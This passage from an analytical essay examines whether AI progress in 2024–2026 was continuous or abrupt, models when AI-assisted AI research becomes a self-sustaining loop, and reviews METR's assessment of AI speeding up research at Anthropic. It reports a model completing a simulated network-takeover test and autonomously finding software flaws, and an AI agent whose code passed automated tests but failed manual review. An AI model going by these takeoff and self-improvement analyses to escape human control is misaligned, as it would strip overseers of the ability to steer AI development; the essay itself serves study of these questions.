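However, the ten-year threshold makes it very easy for progress in such a fast-moving field to count as continuous. Even at 3.3 points a year, a single step would have to be 33 points to reach the threshold, which is the entire gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, it would have to be 140 points. A government that found AI two years further along than it had expected would have good reason to call that a jump, even though it would fall well short of AI Impacts'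 threshold.

The absence of a very large jump so far is also weak evidence that AI progress can't include one. In the trends AI Impacts studied, which it chose because they looked likely to contain jumps, about 1.4 percent of new data points were robust jumps equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. The ECI record has changed about twenty times since GPT-4. Even if AI were as prone to such jumps as those technologies, there would be about a 75 percent chance of seeing none in twenty records.

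### Jump or change of slope

Epoch's method requires its trend lines to meet, so it can't show whether scores jumped in September 2024. If they did, a connected line would have to start rising earlier to reach the later scores, which may be why the fit puts the break in April, five months before the first reasoning model. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a similar puzzle in another series, where the faster trend begins in February or March 2024 and already includes several models that don't reason in steps. Either the connected fit misdates the change, or something besides reasoning had already sped up AI progress.

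Epoch's April 2026 report compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of the four measures, two separate lines predicted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a slope two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from these data whether there was a jump.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, although it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. The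 acceleration may therefore be weaker in work that is harder to check.

Even if the jump was real, the change in slope has mattered much more since. In September 2024, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, a lead of about nine months. If we extend the line for other models at its old rate, the gap had grown to 18 points by June 2026. About three quarters of that gap came from the steeper slope, so a forecast that included the jump but assumed progress would then return to its old pace would have been far too low.

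### Why single tests look abrupt

Steady progress can look like a sudden breakthrough on a single test. Suppose ability rises by 14 ECI points a year, and a test has a slope of a = 0.5 in the formula above. Scores then stay close to zero for years, climb from 10 to 90 percent over 8.8 points, or about seven and a half months, and stay close to 100 percent afterward. A composite score can still rise smoothly because different tests go through their steep middle sections at different times.

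ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the same standard software around the model, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Taken alone, these scores look like a jump from near-total failure to fairly reliable success in six months.

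The rise is much more regular if we treat the percentages as chances of success and convert them to odds. The odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They grew 86-fold in the first four months, or about threefold a month, and 3.9-fold in the next six weeks, or about 2.7-fold a month. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of anything unusual happening as the score rose from under 10% to over 50%.

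AI Impacts would not calculate a discontinuity here, because its method requires at least two earlier data points. A trend through the near-zero scores of older models would not help, because its slope would also be close to zero and almost any improvement would count as centuries of progress. Scores also depend on the software used with the model. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. A comparison that switched setups would have shown a 37-point jump without any change in the model.

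Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a harder case. It was the first model to complete a UK AI Security Institute test in which an attacker has to carry out a long chain of steps to take full control of a simulated company network. As with the fifty-step jobs earlier, a first success can follow from gradual progress. If an attack had thirty steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 96 percent would raise the share of completed attacks from 4 to 29 percent.

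That calculation shows only that a gradual explanation is possible. Epoch's September data contain no score for Mythos Preview, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview, scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview was equally capable, it was about three points above Epoch's trend line for April, or two and a half months ahead. To be a full year ahead, it would have needed a score of about 174, which the public record did not reach until November. But a composite of fifty tests is poorly suited to detecting a jump in one skill. A model could improve enormously at hacking and raise its composite score very little, and hacking is one of the skills in which a sudden jump would be most dangerous.

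METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time, can't settle the matter either. It rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so its tests were nearing their limit when Mythos Preview appeared. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that if the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 then gave way to the old pace, AI would still have gained about two years of ordinary progress. One reader noted in the comments that on the stricter horizon, which requires 80 percent success, growth had already returned to roughly its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3, which looks more like a one-off gain than a lasting acceleration.

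### Whether a smooth curve can always be found

Yudkowsky expected people to defend the slow view with curves like these. Commenting on Christiano's essay in 2021, he predicted that after any fast takeoff, someone would look back and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. He argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano that some part of any process will look continuous to someone who looks for it, even when the process has abrupt effects on the world. If he is right, a smooth curve found afterwards is very weak evidence about whether anyone could have seen the change coming.

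AI Impacts' own cases partly support him. The Great Eastern, a British steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size on the usual assumption of linear or exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper over time. The choice of quantity can matter just as much, and someone could choose one that makes a jump look gradual. Nuclear weapons were a jump of thousands of years in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. Its evidence on cost is weak.

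The two men argued about this in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a discussion from September 2021. Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year, and Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero had arrived five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky suspected him of using a "hindsightful metric", picked afterwards to make the past look predictable, and said the obvious choice was Elo, the rating system used in chess. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before DeepMind's Go programs beat any professional, and that his stones were fixed amounts of Elo. He redid the calculation. Earlier programs had gained about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that was 16 years of progress in five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing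 for faster hardware and the inflation of ratings by self-play, he settled on about ten years.

Christiano's estimate roughly doubled within a few hours, which shows how much freedom there is in such calculations. But the episode also counts against Yudkowsky's strongest claim. Christiano was looking for continuity and used a measure from before the event, yet he still found a jump at about AI Impacts' threshold, so measures of this kind can reveal jumps in AI.

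Christiano's explanation was that few people had worked on Go, so one well-funded team could leap ahead of them. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology grows into an industry, because many competitors will already have taken the easy gains. The September 2024 step fits this reasonably well, since it was several times smaller than AlphaZero's and came from a far larger industry. It was still bigger than steady investment alone would suggest, because *METR Time Horizons* finds that the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in computing costs.

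Few of the measures used to judge the years since 2023 existed beforehand. World output did, and Christiano based his definition of slow takeoff on it in 2018. Yudkowsky accepted it as a natural measure but did not think smooth growth would be reassuring. He expected output to stay smooth because it combines so many separate activities that AI could hardly move it before the end. The two also set a test in advance with their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch published the method behind the ECI only in 2025, after the reasoning models had appeared, so the index's record of the September 2024 step was reconstructed afterwards.

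Still, Epoch used the ECI to look for accelerations and found one, so it doesn't seem to have designed the index to look smooth. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists better detection of rapid accelerations as a goal and acknowledges that its method assumes a single sudden break, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

A forecast is a fairer test for jumps than a line fitted to past scores. Epoch fitted a line to models released up to June 2026 and expected a new record in early September to score about 165, with a 90 percent range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in mid-November, right at the top of the forecast range of 164.5 to 174.1, though this comparison is rough because Epoch had refitted the scale by then. If the refit left Astra's score at 167, the record rose seven points in a little over two months, which is about half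 a year of progress. Another release like it would suggest that the slope is changing again. METR's figures for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, already suggest this.

### Smooth scores and abrupt effects

Even perfectly smooth progress on every measure of capability might not reassure anyone. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but the AI passes the people it competes with only in the second.

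While the ECI rose steadily, world output hardly responded, AI revenue grew several-fold a year, and software security changed more abruptly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The model's announcement in April included the claim that it could find such flaws on its own. The ECI record rose by less than one point between late April and June.

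Some of the spike is probably due to timing, because companies often disclose a flaw only after fixing it, and many began searching with new tools at about the same time. It is also a much smaller event than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. But it is an example of what he described in 2021, when he compared AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, with its successor, AlphaFold 2. He wrote that the first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Software companies in March 2026 could have known the ECI trend exactly and still not have known that, within the next few points, models would be able to find serious flaws without human help.

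## When AI that helps AI research becomes a self-sustaining loop

AI that helps with AI research becomes a self-sustaining loop when each gain in capability raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Estimates from September 2026 put the loop at between a tenth and three fifths of the strength it would need. These estimates rest on thin data, and the loop is probably getting stronger. In public debate, people often infer an intelligence explosion from the share of code that AI writes, without considering whether the loop meets this condition.

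### The stages between AI-written code and an explosion

Someone who says that AI is improving itself could mean any of these:

1. AI writes most of the code at AI laboratories.
2. AI completes whole tasks that researchers delegate to it.
3. Researchers get more done.
4. The whole field of AI advances faster.
5. The speed-up feeds itself, so progress keeps accelerating.
6. Developing better AI needs no human work.

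People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two researchers found in a note for METR (2026) that some writers apply the term whenever a model's abilities help make better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, distinguishes "weak" recursion, in which a technology is a key input to its own production, from a strong kind.

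In September the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton that evaluates AI agents, objected to people who took Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI was leading as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion. He wrote that delegating tasks differs from automating them, that automating tasks differs from automating a whole process, and that none of this amounts to faster progress, recursive self-improvement or an explosion. He is right that reaching one of these stages doesn't imply reaching the next.

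An AI that writes code can complete whole tasks only if it also notices its mistakes. Naam cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the company's models completed only 86 percent of research tasks without help, even though each task would take a person less than fifteen minutes. Somebody still has to watch for the other 14 percent, and may not know in advance which tasks those will be.

AI that completes tasks helps researchers get more done only if the tasks were worth doing and the time saved goes to something useful. Narayanan points to software companies, many of which now have AI write nearly all of their code. These companies release new versions somewhat faster and still need engineers, but he finds it unclear whether their users have gained much. He thinks we should expect the same in AI research by default. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a software company's improvements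 have to matter to customers with their own habits and budgets, while a laboratory can try a new training method on its own computers and keep it if the scores go up.

More productive researchers speed up a field only if they are not all producing the same thing. Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox" in which individual scientists produce more than they used to, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He suspects that AI makes this worse, since people who consult the same few models tend to arrive at similar ideas. Unlike most sciences, AI research can use benchmark scores to track its progress. But he could fairly answer that progress becomes clear only in retrospect, and that a field which chases its scores may be optimising for the wrong thing.

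Acceleration in AI progress can become self-sustaining before or after AI research is fully automated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI can keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and chips. By this definition, a laboratory with a constant staff of a thousand could have a self-sustaining loop while still needing all of them. Progress could also slow at a fully automated laboratory if ideas became harder to find faster than its AI improved. I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

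The last stage, "full" recursive self-improvement, had not arrived by October 2026. That month, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. Narayanan doubts that reaching this stage would be decisive. He expects AI to take over every task that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because it helps people stay in control. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

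### What the remaining human work does to the total

How much a bottleneck holds back depends on its size. Suppose AI makes a share f of some work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Work that took one hour now takes (1 − f) + f/k hours, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster, the total speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.

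| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work is 8 times faster | That work is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If people kept only 5 percent of the work, as in the bottom row, research could still run almost 20 times as fast. Most observers would call that an explosion, which makes Narayanan's bottleneck less reassuring. The human share could also shrink as AI learned to do more of the work between tasks.

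Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That figure can't be used as k in the formula, which would give 1.8 times as much work done, because k is the speed of coding and Anthropic reported the amount of code. The formula also assumes that every project needs the same mix of code and other work. On that assumption, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double the number of projects they finished, and therefore at most double their code. An eightfold rise means that the mix has changed, or that much of the new code does very little.

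Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a model in which the mix of code and other work can change. In its simplest version, a researcher who spends half their time on code has an output of √(code × other work). Producing eight times the code with the same amount of other work then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

This result barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a fairly poor replacement (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers shift time to the other work and spend 17 percent of the day coding. Coding must then be 23 times as fast as before to explain the extra code, and their output is 2.7 times what it was. If code is a fairly good replacement (an elasticity of 2), they spend 83 percent of the day coding, at a little under five times the old speed, and their output is 2.9 times what it was.

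The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a METR trial with the tools of early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when allowed to use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.8 leaves 4.4 times the code and 2.1 times the output. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave 2.7 times the useful code and 1.6 times the output. Kwa settled on about 2.5, leaving out any help that AI gives with work other than coding.

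Research also needs chips, so researchers who get 2.8 times as much done don't make AI progress 2.8 times as fast. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this rule, with no extra chips, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done speed up research by a factor of 1.8, and those who get 1.6 times as much done speed it up by a factor of 1.3. They would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double the pace. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with its statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of its progress.

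### When ideas get harder to find

Whether the pace will keep rising depends on how quickly research gets harder. In a standard model from the economist Charles Jones, the rate of new discoveries depends on research effort and the stock of existing ideas. Existing ideas can speed up discovery by providing better tools, or slow it down because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

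Davidson expresses this with r, the number of times a technology doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research ever put into it. For AI software, a doubling in quality can mean that training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power. *The AI explosion might never happen* discusses r from a more sceptical position.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research it does per month. If r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, and the AI works twice as fast, so it takes the same time. If r = 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, and arrives sooner than the last. If r = 0.5, it takes four times as much research and arrives later. In general each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year,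 the next few take this many months:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

In the top row, the times add up to no more than 41 months however many doublings we include, so the formula gives infinite progress in under three and a half years, which can't literally happen. Ord shows in his Forethought paper that such a curve requires the time between a model and the successor it helps to build to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a successor always takes at least three months, capability stays finite at every date, though growth can still be faster than exponential because each successor may bring a larger gain than the last.

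When people still do much of the research, the loop sustains itself only if r multiplied by how strongly research effort responds to better software exceeds 1. This product is the strength of the loop, and an r above 1 doesn't guarantee that it is high enough. If doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 19 percent, which is a quarter of a doubling on a log scale, r would have to be above 4.

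The strength of the loop can also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. If a training run spends half of its computing power on a step that AI can improve and half on a step that it can't, perfecting the first step halves the computing power the run needs, and AI can then reduce it no further. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several prominent researchers have said that AI so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. A better model can presumably reach higher, so large gains this year don't show whether models are becoming able to make harder improvements faster than the easy ones run out.

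A loop above the threshold might also accelerate only some abilities. AI research mainly needs skill at improving algorithms, which computers can test easily. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which progress in this skill accelerates while progress in the broader abilities that matter to the economy doesn't, perhaps because those depend on data that is hard to get. A self-sustaining loop could then run inside the laboratories for some time without the large economic effects that Christiano expected. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover methods that quickly broaden the progress, such as a way of learning from far fewer examples.

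### Computing power as a second input

The r = 2 row of the table is based on the assumption that thought alone drives research. In practice, researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product.

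In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that an explosion has to meet two conditions. AI has to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, and thought has to be able to replace chips fairly easily. Economists measure the ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, as in Kwa's model, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. Suppose thought and chips start out equally important, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI supplies a thousand times as much thought:

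| Elasticity of substitution | Research output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the bottleneck formula with f = 0.5, so even unlimited thought could only double output. Any elasticity below 1 eventually caps output, at a level that depends on the numbers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity, or how easily thinking can replace chips, from data on AI companies and got contradictory answers. Thinking replaces chips easily in their baseline model, but not in a second version that treats experiments at the scale of the largest models as the ones that matter. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough about large models from experiments on small ones. If they can, a clever AI could learn a lot from the chips it already has by choosing better experiments and stopping the hopeless ones early. Cunningham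 and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive.

A shortage of chips could also limit how much good ideas help after AI has found them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements to algorithms have helped most in very large training runs. In their extreme example, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is fixed at 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10 and capability reaches 100. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

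However, AI revenue pays for more chips, as Altman pointed out, and the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model includes this spending on chips in the loop. The combined feedback through research and revenue then has to pass the threshold, which it may do even if research alone would not. But customers have to find uses for the AI, and factories have to make the chips, so this loop can't run in days or weeks and would look much more like Christiano's slow takeoff than Yudkowsky's foom.

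### Estimates of the loop's present strength

Cunningham and colleagues also quantify their condition. They leave out revenue and first estimate r, the return on research. They estimate that AI algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. They then use the Epoch Capabilities Index to connect software with research effort. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has gone with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

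They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. It wasn't clear then that AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold rise.

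The loop would then have about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. This estimate is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and because it describes people's work rather than research as a whole. Under Greenblatt's rule, making staff four times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 2.1. That is 5 percent per point, which would give the loop a third of the necessary strength.

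The best reply is that 9 percent is an average, while the condition is about the latest gain. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of those points and again over the last 4, each of the last 4 added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the figure is probably rising, and nobody outside the companies has the data to calculate it point by point. In their note for METR, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

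The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are growing faster than assumed but algorithms are not improving faster, the return on research is lower and the threshold is higher.

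Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Using Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, that would mean AI had made research as a whole about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. The two estimates therefore differ mainly about how much AI helps today. Naam's range fits Kwa's model quite well if much of the new code has little value.

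Naam assumes that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, even after AI can work on its own. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first type and on the second, in which powerful models train smaller ones. He expects fully autonomous improvement eventually, but thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He also argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, because OpenAI's figures show its models reliably completing only research tasks of about fifteen minutes.

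That last piece of evidence is about autonomy, which is different from the strength of the loop. An assistant that needs help every fifteen minutes can still make a researcher much more productive, and a loop can sustain itself with researchers still involved. A five- to tenfold gap could also close quickly. If the strength of the loop doubled every year, it would pass the threshold in 2.3 to 3.3 years, around 2029. Naam's estimate gives good reason to doubt that an explosion was under way in September 2026, but it is a much weaker forecast for the end of the decade. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

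Imas and Luis Garicano accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they show that each unit of progress has cost more research spending than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

New ideas probably do get harder to find, but a self-sustaining loop doesn't need them to stay easy. If each doubling of software efficiency takes three times as much research as the last but makes AI four times as productive at research, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Past spending shows how fast the research requirement grows, but little about how much each doubling raises AI's research productivity, because people did most of the research in that period. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from evidence on past progress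 that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could more than offset diminishing returns.

Progress may also be getting more expensive partly because of the scale used to measure it. On the Epoch index, 4.5 points correspond to a doubling of computing power, so each extra point takes about 17 percent more computing power than the last, and spending per point would rise even if researchers found new ideas as easily as ever. Still, Garicano and Imas have identified a real constraint, because a company can triple its research budget only so many times before investors stop funding it.

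### Why a constant doubling of speed isn't enough

Suppose that growth in staff and chips would by itself double the efficiency of AI software every year. A loop with a strength of 0.5 turns each gain into a further gain half as large, which leads to another half as large again. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2, so software now doubles every six months. In general, a loop of strength s eventually makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be without the loop:

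| Strength of the loop | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A loop that makes progress exactly twice as fast year after year has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. It amplifies the effect of adding staff and chips, but progress would slow if the company stopped adding them. If that happened and r were 1, the next four doublings would take about 7, 10, 14 and 20 months instead of 6 months each. In a self-sustaining loop, each doubling would take less time than the last, even after the company stopped growing.

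A one-off doubling of researchers' productivity does even less. Suppose research inputs and software efficiency both triple every year, and a new AI tool permanently makes every researcher twice as productive but never improves. Progress doubles in speed at first, but the researchers use up the accessible ideas sooner, and the pace gradually returns to what it was. Software efficiency ends up twice what it would have been, a lead of less than eight months at the old rate.

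According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR's November report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. A doubled rate is equally consistent with a loop whose strength stays near 0.5 for years and one whose strength is passing 0.5 on its way to 1. Only later measurements that account for the growth in spending on chips can distinguish the two. If the speed-up from AI rose from 2 to 3 and then to 5 over two years, while staff and chips grew no faster than before, the strength of the loop would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.67 and then to 0.8.

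## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

In October 2026, AI was probably making research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it. This estimate is based on an eleven-week investigation by METR, and the true value could easily be as low as 1.2 or a little above 2. METR studied only one company, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the change is large, because eighteen months earlier METR had found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

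### From slower to faster

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed jobs they already needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided which of the 246 jobs they could use AI for. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), jobs took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

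METR couldn't fully explain the gap. Quentin Anthony, one of the 16, suggested that people keep asking the model for a complete solution, even when it rarely works, because they enjoy this more than working through the problem themselves. When METR gave an AI agent a few of the same jobs to do alone, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

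The trial was good evidence about programmers who knew their own code extremely well and used early-2025 tools. Better tools came out within months, so METR ran a follow-up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes the newer data. But by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it.

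This makes a real speed-up hard to detect. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25 hours out of 100. If she leaves the five jobs that AI helps with out of the trial, the trial will show no time saved. The follow-up therefore probably understated how much AI helped, but METR couldn't tell by how much.

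Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people judging their own speed, which the 2025 programmers did badly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

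Accurate reports of speed can also overstate how much AI helps. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a set of charts in one hour that would have taken her twelve by hand. She can truthfully report that she worked twelve times as fast, but without AI she would never have spent twelve hours on those charts. If they were worth two hours of her time, AI only doubled the value of what she produced in that hour.

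Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes the same point about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026. Read straightforwardly, the claim means that AI would help Anthropic as much as if, without AI, every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, with no loss of quality or burnout. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

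### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly publish figures on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic says that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code its staff merged into the company's shared software. Staff were also merging eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

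Two of Anthropic's other results come from fixed tests. On its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the other test, each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. The second result is impressive, but the task has a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue, in research as well as engineering.

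In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work itself under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led under 1 percent of the research in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

Even an accurate index would not measure the research speed-up. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The actual speed-up could be lower, because Claude's work takes time and people have to supervise it, or higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

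OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But a person had to step in on more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making "strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

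None of these figures compares research with AI to the same research without it. METR's trial made that comparison for programmers doing their own work, but nobody is likely to run such a trial on a whole AI company. The alternative is to compare the company's progress with its own past and consider what else might have changed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with internal data that Anthropic had never before shown to an outside evaluator. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse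 the data.

METR obtained test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and records of how efficiently the company trained and ran its models. It also saw data on staff numbers, computing power, code output and spending on AI agents. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including the caveat that Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive even for METR.

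The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also described this speedup as Anthropic making about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

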